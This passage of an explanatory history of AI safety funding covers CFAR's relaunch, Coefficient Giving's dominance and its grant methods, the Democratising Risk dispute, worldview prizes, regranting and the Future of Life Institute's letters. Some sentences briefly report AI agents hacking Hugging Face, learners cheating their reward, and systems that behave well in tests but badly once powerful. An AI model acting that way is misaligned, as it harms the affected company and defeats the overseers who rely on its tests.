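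About two-thirds of the classes were old ones. The new material included pride in craftsmanship, where people find the energy for difficult work, and the economist Friedrich Hayek's ideas about how knowledge scattered among many people gets combined. Salamon wanted the workshops to feel like a convention of hobbyists from many philosophical schools, where guests might teach the instructors something. At the November workshop, guests spent three and a half hours taking turns as "hero" and "sidekick". The hero chose what to work on, and the sidekick followed instructions for about ten minutes. This was the most popular activity in the exit survey.

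The new CFAR no longer aims to recruit people to AI safety or to persuade them about AI policy. Its instructors work very part-time, partly so that they can consider closing the organisation without losing their livelihood. Salamon said, however, that her own motives had a complicated relation to AI safety. She hoped that if people got used to trusting their own judgement, the rationalist community might become less inclined to help AI companies.

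Duncan Sabien, a former curriculum director who wrote CFAR's handbook and left in 2019, advised people not to go. In the comments on CFAR's announcement, he wrote that certain staff had put their own agendas ahead of participants' interests, and that these agendas were often undisclosed and not only about AI. He had heard Salamon say before that she had understood and fixed the problems. He thought more than 95% of participants had been unaffected, and said he could not give details because of constraints he could not explain.

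Salamon denied that staff had neglected their duty of care, and said she had generally told participants when she hoped to recruit them. But she admitted mistakes in the group's culture and its effect on how people thought. Another commenter had found CFAR very helpful, but thought its groups had often damaged people's thinking and doubted that small fixes would be enough. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute between Sabien and Salamon without specifics. Favourable reviews help less than one might expect, because if 5% of participants were badly treated, ten alumni chosen at random would all report good treatment about 60% of the time.

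In the fundraising post, Salamon acknowledged the objections and asked to hear others. She planned to review CFAR's principles every three months and to say publicly if she changed her mind, but she did not promise to follow them. She was wary of donations from effective altruists looking for a proven way to turn money into lives saved, and she no longer asked anyone to give CFAR money on the grounds that it would help with AI.

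At the time of the post, CFAR had about $129,000, enough for four months, and needed roughly $200,000 in donations to get comfortably through 2026. The November workshop had lost about $28,400, and CFAR planned about four more for the following year. If necessary, it could sell its venue on the Californian coast to cover a few years of expenses. Salamon admitted that she had no proven plan for funding CFAR without its old appeal to AI donors. If the new approach could not cover its costs, she intended to close CFAR rather than return to the old one.

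## Open Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving, a dominant funder with views of its own

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has been the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety for most of the past decade. It funded both MIRI and CFAR. Its staff disagree about AI and have paid outsiders to challenge their views. But a foundation that supplies more than half of a field's donations affects what researchers work on, even if it doesn't intend to.

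### How one foundation came to supply most of the money

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation that Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz started in 2011 to give away Moskovitz's Facebook fortune. Forbes India's *Change agents* traces the couple's early interest in AI to effective altruism. About a decade ago they gave $1 million to the Future of Life Institute to reduce the risks of AI, and in 2017 their foundation gave $30 million to OpenAI's non-profit.

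When Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015, very few other philanthropists took it seriously. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the field was so small that the foundation mostly paid for training and new research centres, and left them free to explore different approaches. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a summer programme that some students ran as a side project. That programme became MATS, which now trains several groups of about 100 researchers a year and reports that over 80% of its alumni work in AI safety and security.

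Open Philanthropy briefly had a rival in 2022. The FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, gave about $32 million to AI safety between February and August, according to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, which analyses the funders' grant records. FTX went bankrupt in November, and many recipients of its later grants had to return the money. Open Philanthropy's giving then grew quickly.

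| Year | Open Philanthropy / Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety |
|---|---|
| 2023 | $46 million |
| 2024 | $168 million |
| 2025 | $351 million |
| 2026 | more than $1 billion expected |

The 2023 figure comes from the analysis of grant records. The others come from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* and cover technical research, security and training, so part of the jump in 2024 may reflect a different way of counting. In August 2026 the foundation committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

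The *ai safety funder bulletin*, a digest of the field's main funders, gives figures that add up to about $554 million in donations for 2025. Coefficient Giving supplied roughly 72% of that, or about 70% by its own lower figure. For 2026, the expected total is about $1.8 billion and Coefficient Giving's share 56%. The share is expected to fall mostly because of giving by Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors, and the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Many of these numbers are guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. The totals also leave out most government spending and the research that AI companies pay for themselves.

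Open Philanthropy's money has also reached researchers through other funders. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals, has received about half its money from Open Philanthropy. The US National Science Foundation announced a $20 million programme on AI safety for 2023 and 2024, and Open Philanthropy paid for $5 million of it. A researcher whom Open Philanthropy had turned down could therefore apply elsewhere and still depend on Open Philanthropy's money.

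### Worldview diversification

In a 2016 essay, Karnofsky called the foundation's method "worldview diversification", meaning that the foundation puts substantial money behind each worldview it finds highly plausible, instead of backing only the one it thinks most likely to be right. A worldview is a set of connected, debatable beliefs that favour one kind of giving. People who give great weight to animal suffering might spend everything on helping farm animals, while people who care mainly about future generations might spend it on preventing catastrophes. Karnofsky's main argument was that a large funder soon runs out of excellent grants in any single cause, after which further money does more good in other causes.

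This method spreads money across causes such as global health, animal welfare and AI, but it does not require any spread within AI safety. A foundation could divide its budget equally among three causes and still give the whole AI share to supporters of one theory.

Within a cause, the foundation has mostly tried to make the last dollar do equal good wherever it goes, which is the condition Kitcher used to divide researchers. Suppose it has $100 million for approaches A and B, and its staff put their chances of being right at 70% and 30%. Suppose also that each doubling of an approach's budget adds the same amount of value if the approach is right. If A receives x million dollars, the expected value is

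0.7 ln x + 0.3 ln(100 − x)

and the last dollar does equal good on both when

0.7/x = 0.3/(100 − x)

so A should get $70 million and B $30 million. But if the staff all mistakenly put B's chance at 3% and A's at 97%, B gets only $3 million. The method divides money according to the staff's beliefs, so it gives little protection against a mistake they share.

Alexander Berger, the chief executive, wrote in the 2025 letter that the foundation had no single theory of how to make AI go well and was spreading its bets. One team now plans for transformative AI within a few years, while the other AI teams hedge across timelines. Berger also warned against funders thinking they have all the answers and treating grantees almost like subcontractors.

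The foundation has made some grants that fit this description. It supported MIRI in 2016 and 2017, although most of its advisers doubted the research. In December 2022 it recommended $6.3 million over three years for the Forecasting Research Institute, which had just run a forecasting tournament. The foundation later described the results as the best recent challenge to its view of AI.

Its donors also limit what it can do. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) says that staff sometimes find outstanding opportunities that Good Ventures chooses not to fund, such as some conservative groups working on AI policy. Staff can recommend these groups to other donors, but the groups cannot count on money from Good Ventures, the field's largest source of funding.

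### How a funder's view spreads without orders

Applicants try to guess what a funder wants. Suppose a researcher thinks project X would be twice as valuable as project Y, but guesses that the funder would support X with probability 0.1 and Y with probability 0.4. Proposing Y then has twice the expected value of proposing X. If the researcher has misjudged the funder, neither discovers the mistake, because nobody submits X. The funder sees many applications for projects like Y and may conclude that good researchers prefer them.

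Grantmakers also rely on the opinions of people they trust, many of whom they have met through earlier grants. Coefficient Giving now makes decisions faster, which could reduce or increase this reliance. A typical grant now needs the approval of only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. If each member of staff independently has a 20% chance of liking an unusual proposal, two people will agree to fund it 4% of the time, but four people will agree only 0.16% of the time. Requiring fewer approvals therefore makes it easier to fund unusual proposals. But faster decisions also leave grantmakers less time to assess people they don't know. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation. Tsimerman had won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, so his reputation was easier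 to check than that of most applicants.

Hiring reinforces these effects. The foundation has funded BlueDot Impact, whose online courses have trained more than 4,500 people, as well as MATS and many of the organisations that employ their graduates. A newcomer can take a course, win a fellowship and find a job, all with the foundation's support. Newcomers can notice which questions lead to jobs without anyone telling them what to believe.

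Leicht's *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch* describes the result among AI policy groups. A few funders with similar ideas of a good organisation chose which groups to start, and closely connected leaders decided which ideas to pursue. Founders then copied what had worked elsewhere. Many groups ended up combining research, public communication and meetings with policymakers, and holding similar views well beyond the belief that AI will be powerful and risky. Leicht considers this a reasonable way to have built a small movement, but thinks it now makes every group vulnerable to the others' mistakes.

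The similarity does not prove that funders caused it, because people who start AI safety groups already share many beliefs and might have built similar organisations with money from twenty donors. Leicht also suggests a solution that does not depend on the existing funders. A group that works mainly on security or employment, or that belongs clearly to one political party, can approach donors who would never support a general AI safety group.

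### The "Democratising Risk" dispute

The best-known complaint about money and dissent in the field concerns *Democratising Risk*, a 2021 paper that Carla Zoe Cremer wrote with Luke Kemp of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The paper argued that existing ways of studying threats to humanity's survival were not fit for purpose and might even increase harm. Cremer and Kemp thought researchers had trouble defining their terms, assessing risks and making room for people with different values. They also wanted researchers to consider the dangers of exceptional measures people might take to prevent a catastrophe.

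They mainly criticised what they called the "techno-utopian approach", which they considered the most influential in the field. It treats the loss of a technologically advanced future as a catastrophe comparable to extinction. They argued that its supporters sorted risks into arbitrary categories and neglected methods that experts on other risks had already developed. They wanted researchers to study how humanity might die out separately from which future would be best, and they wanted policy recommendations to be more democratic.

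Cremer's *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023) describes the paper as an attempt to give other approaches some breathing space in a field that effective altruists funded, staffed and led. When the paper came out in December 2021, Cremer described on the EA Forum how people had reacted to drafts. Many readers had disagreed respectfully and improved the arguments. Others had alleged poor scholarship and bad intentions. Some senior scholars had tried to stop publication, largely because they feared it would offend funders. They worried that anyone who criticised leading effective altruists would be unable to get money from funders such as Open Philanthropy. By Cremer's account, the paper's two authors had lost sleep, friends, collaborators and mentors over it.

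The authors said they did not know whether the fears about funding were justified, and they described no threat from any funder. If their account is accurate, researchers tried to suppress criticism on behalf of a foundation that may never have wanted them to. The foundation could not easily have corrected them, since people who fear offending a funder are unlikely to ask it whether their fear is justified.

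Some of the critics whom Cremer described replied that the techno-utopian approach did not exist, or at least did not dominate, and that the community was already diverse and welcomed criticism. In the online discussion, one reader agreed that funders should not demand agreement. But the reader argued that funders could consider the quality of a researcher's past work, and that an unorthodox approach should not guarantee anyone an income. Another reader answered that people find it hard to separate the quality of research from their disagreement with its conclusions, or even from their opinion of its author.

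Both readers had a point. A funder that paid for every unorthodox proposal would waste money, and some of the work might do harm. But a rejection letter may not show whether the funder turned the work down because it was weak or because it was unwelcome. Outsiders could tell more easily if the funder published its reasons or could point to critics whose work it had supported.

The paper favoured breaking up the large funding bodies. A participant in the discussion observed that if there were more funders, and they deferred less to one another, repeated rejection would be better evidence that someone's work was poor. Suppose each funder rejects 90% of poor proposals and 60% of good unorthodox ones. One rejection multiplies the odds that a proposal is poor, rather than good and unorthodox, by 1.5. Five independent rejections multiply them by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. But if all five funders follow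 the same adviser's advice, five rejections provide no more evidence than one.

The same participant warned that if funders disagreed too much, they would pay for projects that others thought harmful, and that the movement might splinter. Another replied that the movement was already at least three movements, concerned with poverty, animals and the long-term future, and that separate funders would make it clearer who was paying for what.

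### Prizes for changing the funder's mind

Two foundations have tried to overcome this reluctance by paying for criticism. In September 2022, *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead et al., 2022) offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that changed the FTX Future Fund's beliefs about AI. Beckstead and colleagues thought the whole subject might be "a misguided sideshow" or might deserve even more attention, and they published Nick Beckstead's own probabilities for critics to challenge.

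| Belief | Probability | $500,000 prize for moving it to |
|---|---|---|
| Someone develops AGI by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% |
| Someone develops AGI by 2100 | 60% | 30% |
| If AGI arrives by 2070, people lose control of it and humanity dies out or loses most of its potential | 15% | 7% or 35% |

The fund offered its largest prize, $1.5 million, for moving the 2043 estimate or the loss-of-control estimate below 3% or above 75%. The loss-of-control estimate started at 15%, so an optimist needed a much weaker argument than a pessimist to win. By Bayes' rule, evidence that lowers a probability from 15% to 3% must be about 5.7 times as likely if the belief is false as if it is true, while evidence that raises it from 15% to 75% must be 17 times as likely if the belief is true as if it is false.

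The fund also had to judge criticism of itself. It arranged for a panel of superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events, to review some of the entries and identify anyone the fund had unfairly passed over. But its staff did not plan to read every entry and would rely partly on people they trusted to tell them which ones to take seriously, so an unknown critic might have to persuade those people first. FTX collapsed seven weeks after the announcement. Beckstead, who had resigned, wrote that the prizes were very unlikely to be paid out and encouraged entrants to send their work to a contest that Open Philanthropy was planning.

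Open Philanthropy launched its AI Worldviews Contest in March 2023 and received 135 entries. Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* lists two prizes of $50,000, two of $37,500 and two of $25,000. Outside the contest, the foundation gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its tournament. The prizes and this funding totalled $300,000, less than 1% of what Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety that year.

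Most of the winners argued that the danger was smaller or further away than Open Philanthropy thought. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow won a first prize for arguing that investors did not expect AI to make everyone rich or kill everyone within 30 years. If investors did expect this, they would have less reason to save and interest rates would be high, but rates were low. Quintin Pope won the other first prize for criticising an analogy between evolution and AI training that MIRI's leaders had used to argue that a system's abilities could suddenly outgrow its good behaviour. David Wheaton, who won a second prize, put the chance that training would produce a deceptive system by default below 1%.

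The judges disagreed widely even before they read the entries. Their probabilities ranged from about 10% to 45% for AGI by 2043, and from about 5% to 50% for an existential catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070. When readers asked how the contest had changed the foundation's views, the organiser replied that the foundation had no single view, and that the winning entries together had not changed the judges' views very much. The winners were less worried than the judges, which was unsurprising because the judges had been looking for the best challenges. One reader was upset that Open Philanthropy appeared to be losing interest in the danger just when it was most urgent.

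Schukraft also wrote that a different panel could reasonably have chosen other winners, and asked researchers not to treat the results as a guide to the foundation's preferences. The warning was sensible, because applicants closely watch a dominant funder. But the contest showed that people could publicly criticise the foundation's central beliefs and be paid by it for doing so. That would have reassured someone with a strong argument about probabilities more than someone like Cremer, who objected to the whole method of assessing such risks.

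Events seem to have changed the foundation's beliefs more than essays did. Berger wrote in 2026 that people who expected AGI soon had predicted events much more accurately than Berger had. The head of the foundation's AI and biosecurity grants gave similar reasons for expecting AGI sooner, including the progress of AI models, AI companies' growing revenue and personal experience of using AI at work. This evidence had moved both of them in the opposite direction from the essay on interest rates.

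### The slow expansion of technical grants

Coefficient Giving has admitted that it was too slow to respond when better AI models made safety experiments more useful, and that it gave technical research only $46 million in 2024. In its 2025 appeal for more funders, it said it was catching up and was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a smaller fund with several donors, had been making independent grants in the meantime. It also acknowledged that, because it held a "concentrated share" of the money, other funders could correct its blind spots.

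In early 2025 the foundation asked researchers for proposals in 21 areas. It planned to spend roughly $40 million, with more available if the proposals were good enough, according to the database Longterm Wiki. The call helped raise its technical giving to $157 million that year, across more than 200 grants. An open call with a long list tells applicants more about what a funder wants than an invitation to send anything promising. But the foundation's staff wrote the list, so researchers whose ideas fell outside the 21 areas still had to guess whether the foundation would be interested.

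The call also rested on Coefficient Giving's belief that technical progress now depended on money and talented people, and no longer on finding useful research paradigms. MIRI's leaders would say that the field still lacks a paradigm that could work. If they are right, most of the 21 areas could fail for the same reason.

The foundation's largest grants in 2026 suggest that it does not fund only experimental work. One supports Tsimerman's institute, which will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. The foundation also approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant ever, for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Irving was previously chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. In *Reflections on AISI*, he wrote that safety teams in AI companies tend to use a fairly narrow set of strategies, partly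 because they focus on what companies do best and partly because of groupthink. He planned for Resolution to pursue several approaches to alignment because he thought no single one was very likely to work. The grant therefore gives his team a large share of the choice between approaches, but the team is not committed to any one of them.

### Regranting, several recommenders and a government fund

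Other funders have tried to allow for disagreement in how they make decisions. In regranting, a project needs only one regrantor's support. If each of ten regrantors independently has a 10% chance of wanting to fund an unusual project, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If they were a committee and at least six had to agree, the chance would be about one in 7,000.

Manifund, a platform that Austin Chen founded in 2023, publishes everything, lets its regrantors decide independently, and can pay a grant within days. According to the *ai safety funder bulletin*, it made 234 grants worth $6 million in 2025, an average of about $26,000. Coefficient Giving made 226 grants that averaged about $1.8 million. Manifund can fund someone to test an odd idea for a few months, but it has too little money to support a rival research programme for years.

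A project needs only one willing regrantor, which helps dangerous projects as well as unusual ones. If nine regrantors refuse a project because they think it would speed up the development of dangerous AI, the tenth can still pay for it. Regranting is therefore better suited to small experiments that do little damage if they fail than to work that could hurt people outside the project.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), funded mainly by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, uses a more elaborate method called the S-process. Several recommenders study the applications separately, and each rates how valuable it would be to give each applicant the next portion of money. They then discuss and revise their ratings. Software goes through the recommenders in turn and allocates each portion where that recommender thinks it would be most valuable, given what the others have already allocated. Tallinn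 can give some recommenders more influence than others. SFF designed the method to favour projects that one recommender is excited about over projects that all of them mildly like.

Suppose three recommenders each control $100,000 and score two charities out of ten. The first charity gets 9, 2 and 2, an average of 4.3, and the second gets 5 from everyone. A committee that followed the average would choose the second charity. If each recommender instead gives their $100,000 to their favourite, the first charity gets $100,000 and the second $200,000.

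SFF gave $35 million through 89 grants in 2025, so it can support whole organisations as well as individuals. But its recommenders are short of time. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), a recommender for the third time, described working well beyond the required hours in 2024 and 2025. Mowshowitz still could not seriously investigate every promising application and had to rely on rules of thumb. If several recommenders use the same rule, such as whether they have heard of the founder, their votes become less independent.

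SFF is not neutral either. Tallinn's published priorities include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches. The S-process lets people with different judgements choose grants, but an applicant who opposes restrictions on AI can still guess what Tallinn would prefer. In 2026 Lightcone Commons adopted the same process for a new fund of about $20 million, with four rounds a year. The fund's first donors include Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund, so it mainly adds new judges rather than a new source of money.

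The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project gets its variety by inviting work from many academic disciplines, including economics, game theory, cognitive science, cryptography and the theory of computation. It usually gives each project between £50,000 and £1 million. People from these disciplines bring different assumptions about what counts as a proof or a good experiment, even if they have never taken a side in AI safety's internal disputes. Some successful applicants also receive computing resources and expert advice, which makes it easier for newcomers to start.

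In February 2026 OpenAI gave the project $7.5 million, bringing the project's total funding to more than £27 million, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. OpenAI said its money would not influence which projects the institute chose. It also said that outsiders should pursue research that would still matter if today's dominant methods stopped working. This arrangement separates the donor from funding decisions better than a private foundation can, but civil servants still choose the topics and reviewers. The project also assumes that alignment is a problem for researchers to solve. Someone who thinks nobody will solve it in time, as MIRI now does, would have to look elsewhere for money to campaign for a halt.

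### New donors and where their money comes from

Open Philanthropy changed its name partly to attract donors other than Good Ventures. It reorganised its work into funds that outside donors can join, covering subjects such as global health, animal welfare and AI safety. In 2025 the money it directed from these donors more than doubled to over $200 million, out of a total of more than $1 billion across all causes.

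Some grantees need these donors for reasons besides the money. Coefficient Giving said that a right-of-centre policy group gains from right-of-centre funders, and a group working on European policy gains from European ones. Many of its leading grantees also want no donor to supply more than half their budget, so an extra dollar from someone else can allow Good Ventures to give another.

A donor who joins a Coefficient Giving fund makes the field less dependent on Moskovitz's fortune, but Coefficient Giving's staff still choose the grants. Donors add independent judgement only if they make their own decisions or hire different advisers. Coefficient Giving advises more than 20 individual donors on AI safety, and has praised Longview and the Tactical Opportunities Fund for advising other donors independently.

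Much of the new money will probably come from AI companies. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that Berger expected AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI sold shares to the public. Anthropic has since done so. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued at about $37.8 billion in total in early 2026. Only part of this money will go to AI safety.

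The new donors may be reluctant to fund work that threatens the source of their wealth. Transformer doubted that MIRI or PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, would receive much of their money. Holly Elmore, the director of PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund the group because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and Karnofsky now works there. In early 2025, partly to remove the appearance of a conflict of interest, Tuna and Moskovitz moved their stake into a non-profit vehicle so that any large profit would go to charity. The stake was worth an estimated $500 million that November. Coefficient Giving may also think PauseAI's campaign is ineffective or mistaken. As with the fears about Cremer's paper, outsiders cannot tell from a refusal which reason mattered.

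The field's money could also disappear all at once. Stan pointed out that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth. Redwood Research, a non-profit that Coefficient Giving supports, helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. In November, Chen (2026) suspected in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that Tallinn and Moskovitz also had much of their wealth in AI. Chen asked how likely the leading companies were to lose around 80% of their value or revenue within two years, and one respondent guessed more than 10%. Another thought such a crash might matter less than it seemed, because donations would be less urgent if AI progress had stalled. But if investors lost interest while the technology kept improving, safety groups would lose money when they still needed it.

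Leicht, in *The Flood*, argued that donors should prepare for the new money by starting organisations that disagree with one another. Leicht was writing about American politics, where the largest AI safety groups had mostly committed to one strategy and one set of allies. Employees of AI companies hold a much wider range of views. Some want to restrict the most advanced models to internal use, while others think releasing them gradually is the only safe way to learn. If these employees find only a few groups to support, they will either fund the existing strategy or keep their money.

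Defenders of that strategy reply that one well-funded coalition is more likely to get a law passed than several small ones. Leicht took this seriously but thought that extra money achieves little once a group has a convincing message and some political allies, so the next million would do more for a group with neither. New groups need time to earn a reputation, and established funders can start them before the new donors arrive. Through Project Tailwind, Coefficient Giving looks for people to found ambitious AI safety organisations, but its own staff decide which founders to support.

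## The Future of Life Institute, from broad research grants to public campaigns

The Future of Life Institute ran the first peer-reviewed competition for AI safety grants in 2015. Elon Musk paid for most of it, and Open Philanthropy paid for the rest. The physicist Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and others had founded the institute in 2014 and worked as volunteers. The institute now has more than 35 staff and is better known for campaigning to stop companies from building AI that surpasses people.

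### The Puerto Rico conference and its open letter

The institute gathered AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. The organising committee included three founders of the AI company DeepMind and senior researchers from Google and Microsoft, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). The organisers kept journalists out and barred participants from sharing one another's remarks without permission. One session asked whether an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, was science or fiction. Hanson and Yudkowsky, who had debated much the same question in 2008, sat on panels.

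The institute then published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which eventually collected 11,251 signatures. The signatories recommended more research on making AI do what people want. They did not mention extinction or ask anyone to build AI more slowly, so people could sign whether they thought disaster was likely or absurd. The deep learning pioneers Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed, as did Yudkowsky and Goertzel, who had long disagreed about how to build AI safely.

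*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), a longer document that accompanied the letter, listed near-term questions about wages, privacy and who should be liable when a self-driving car kills someone. It also described four problems in computer science. Verification means proving that a system meets its formal requirements, and validity means checking that those requirements are the right ones. Security means protecting the system from tampering, and control means making sure people can correct it once it is running.

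"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" explains why verifying an AI system does not guarantee that it will behave as people want. A proof shows only that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. The assumptions may be false in the real world, or the requirements may be badly chosen. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner required to clean up as much dirt as possible could repeatedly dump out the same dirt and clean it up again.

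The long-term priorities concerned systems that outperform people at most mental tasks. Russell and colleagues compared a modest research budget to home insurance, which is worth buying even if the house will probably never burn down. They did not argue that such systems were likely, so researchers could support long-term work without accepting MIRI's theory or anyone's forecast.

### How the institute chose 37 projects

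Musk pledged $10 million after seeing how many leading researchers had signed the letter, according to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. The institute set aside about $6 million of the money for a first round of grants.

Under the Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), applicants for project grants sent a summary of 300 to 500 words, and a panel chose which of them could submit a full proposal. Outside experts reviewed the proposals confidentially, and a panel of scientists ranked them by expected benefit per dollar. The institute expected to spend roughly half the money on computer science, a fifth on policy and the rest on education, law, ethics and economics, but planned to adjust this to suit the applications. Its criteria committed it to a goal but not to a particular method. They excluded research meant only to make AI more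 capable and gave priority to work that would help if AI became far more capable than it was then.

Nearly 300 teams applied and 37 won grants. The institute planned to give them about $7 million, including $1,186,000 from Open Philanthropy, but later put the total at $6.5 million. The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to a centre for AI policy under Bostrom. Other grants funded research on AI's economic effects and on human control of weapons.

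The Future of Life Institute funded two projects based on opposite views of mathematical proof, without deciding which was right. Its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* lists a MIRI project to find formal foundations for aligned AI and to improve simple models of an agent that does not resist correction. It also lists a project at IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, whose researchers thought such proofs depended on unrealistic assumptions. They pointed to the problem with Löb's theorem that MIRI was trying to solve, in which each generation of AI can place less trust in the next. They proposed letting a system make small, reversible changes to itself and keep only those that experience supported. According to MIRI's theory, this would be dangerous because a system could behave well throughout its tests and badly once it became powerful.

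Open Philanthropy noticed that few of the winning projects involved deep learning. The institute had told finalists that requests below $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew, possibly because the grants were too small to be worth the effort.

The choice of judges also mattered. Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy, argued that 11 proposals should advance to the second stage. Ten did, and four of those won grants. Open Philanthropy staff thought these proposals would probably have failed at the first stage without him (*April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute*, 2017).

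By then the grants had led to 43 peer-reviewed papers. The open letter had also helped prompt an official at the US National Science Foundation to contact Russell, who argued for similar language in one of the foundation's calls for proposals. But Open Philanthropy had become more worried that some researchers were describing their existing work as safety research without trying to solve new problems. It also thought eight grants had gone to effective altruists who would probably have done similar work anyway. The grants may therefore have widened the field less than the list of projects suggests.

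### Krakovna's portfolio

In *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (2017), Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the institute, offered a way to decide which assumptions a field had neglected. She arranged research groups by how closely they expected future AI to resemble present systems. Safety researchers in industry tended to expect a closer resemblance than MIRI did.

People who expect future AI to resemble current systems have good reason to experiment on current ones. If a program that learns by trial and error already finds ways to cheat its reward, a more capable one will probably find cleverer ways. People who expect future AI to be very different have more reason to work from first principles or look for new designs that would be safe. Krakovna warned that the arrangement of groups was approximate because views varied within them, especially at Bostrom's institute in Oxford.

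Groups also differed on whether to write down human values directly or have AI learn them from data, and on whether advanced AI would be one unified agent or many separately trained parts. MIRI studied unified agents. Krakovna knew of little work on many-part systems besides Eric Drexler's and wanted more people to study them.

Krakovna considers research worthwhile if it helps cover the range of reasonable assumptions. By that standard, MIRI's controversial work qualified because nobody else worked from the same combination of assumptions. A funder that followed this rule would support some neglected ideas even if its staff thought them unlikely, whereas a funder that allocated money according to probability might give them almost nothing. But somebody would still have to decide which assumptions were reasonable.

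Krakovna also suggested choosing grants by lottery from all the proposals judged good enough. Suppose 60 proposals pass and the funder can afford 30. If 12 of the 60 rest on an assumption the judges dislike, judges who ranked the proposals might reject all 12, but a lottery would fund six of them on average. Krakovna thought the 2015 grants had already made the field more varied by attracting researchers from different backgrounds.

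### The pause letter of 2023

The Future of Life Institute combined research with campaigning from early on. Its *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016) names its grants and open letters as the year's main results. Open Philanthropy described the institute's plan to spend about $100,000 on persuading universities, cities and others not to invest in the production of new nuclear weapons. In 2023 the institute began asking for something that many of its earlier allies opposed.

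On 22 March the institute published a letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Companies and outside experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules, and governments would set up regulators and make companies liable for harm. The opening paragraph cites the "widely-endorsed" Asilomar AI Principles, which the institute had created in 2017, so the organisers were using an earlier agreement to support a much more specific demand.

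More than 30,000 people signed, including Musk, Soares and Krakovna, who by then worked at DeepMind. But several prominent signatories of the 2015 letter did not:

- Yudkowsky thought it was a step in the right direction, but that six months was far too short.
- Hinton still worked at Google and was avoiding criticism of any company, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023).
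- Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, did not sign either.
- LeCun's name appeared on the list, but he said he had not signed. A commenter on *FLI open letter pause giant AI experiments* complained that the organisers had done too little to prevent false signatures.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported that four experts whose work the letter cited had also expressed concern.

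Mowshowitz (2023), in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, supported the letter but thought it confused harms a company might deal with after releasing a system, such as propaganda or job losses, with human extinction, which nobody could reverse. He also worried about the demand that developers be confident a powerful system's effects would be positive, because almost no new technology could meet that standard. He thought the pause would barely slow progress but would give companies practice at cooperating before they urgently needed to.

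Two months later, Altman, Hassabis, Hinton and Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The three company leaders were therefore willing to acknowledge the danger publicly, but not to endorse a pause. No pause followed, and Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected the letter to stop the companies, which he thought were trapped in a race.

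### From a pause to a prohibition

The Future of Life Institute also lobbied for laws. According to its *Policy and Research*, it recommended that the European Union's AI Act cover general-purpose systems and ban more kinds of manipulation. In the United States, it promotes state and federal bills and sent proposals for a national AI plan to President Trump's administration. At the United Nations, it supports a treaty on autonomous weapons. In 2015, it had listed whether to ban some of these weapons as a research question.

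In October 2025 the institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* reported that the organisers also recruited the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck to reach Trump's supporters. Russell said the signatories were asking only for adequate safety measures, not a ban in the usual sense. Soares supported the statement but would have worded it differently.

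In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, Tegmark (2025) said that he had invited the heads of all the leading US AI companies to sign the statement and that none had signed. The invitees presumably included Musk, who had founded the AI company xAI after signing the pause letter. Tegmark divided the AI safety community into people who wanted to race to superintelligence safely and people who did not want to race at all. He hoped the statement would make this division more visible.

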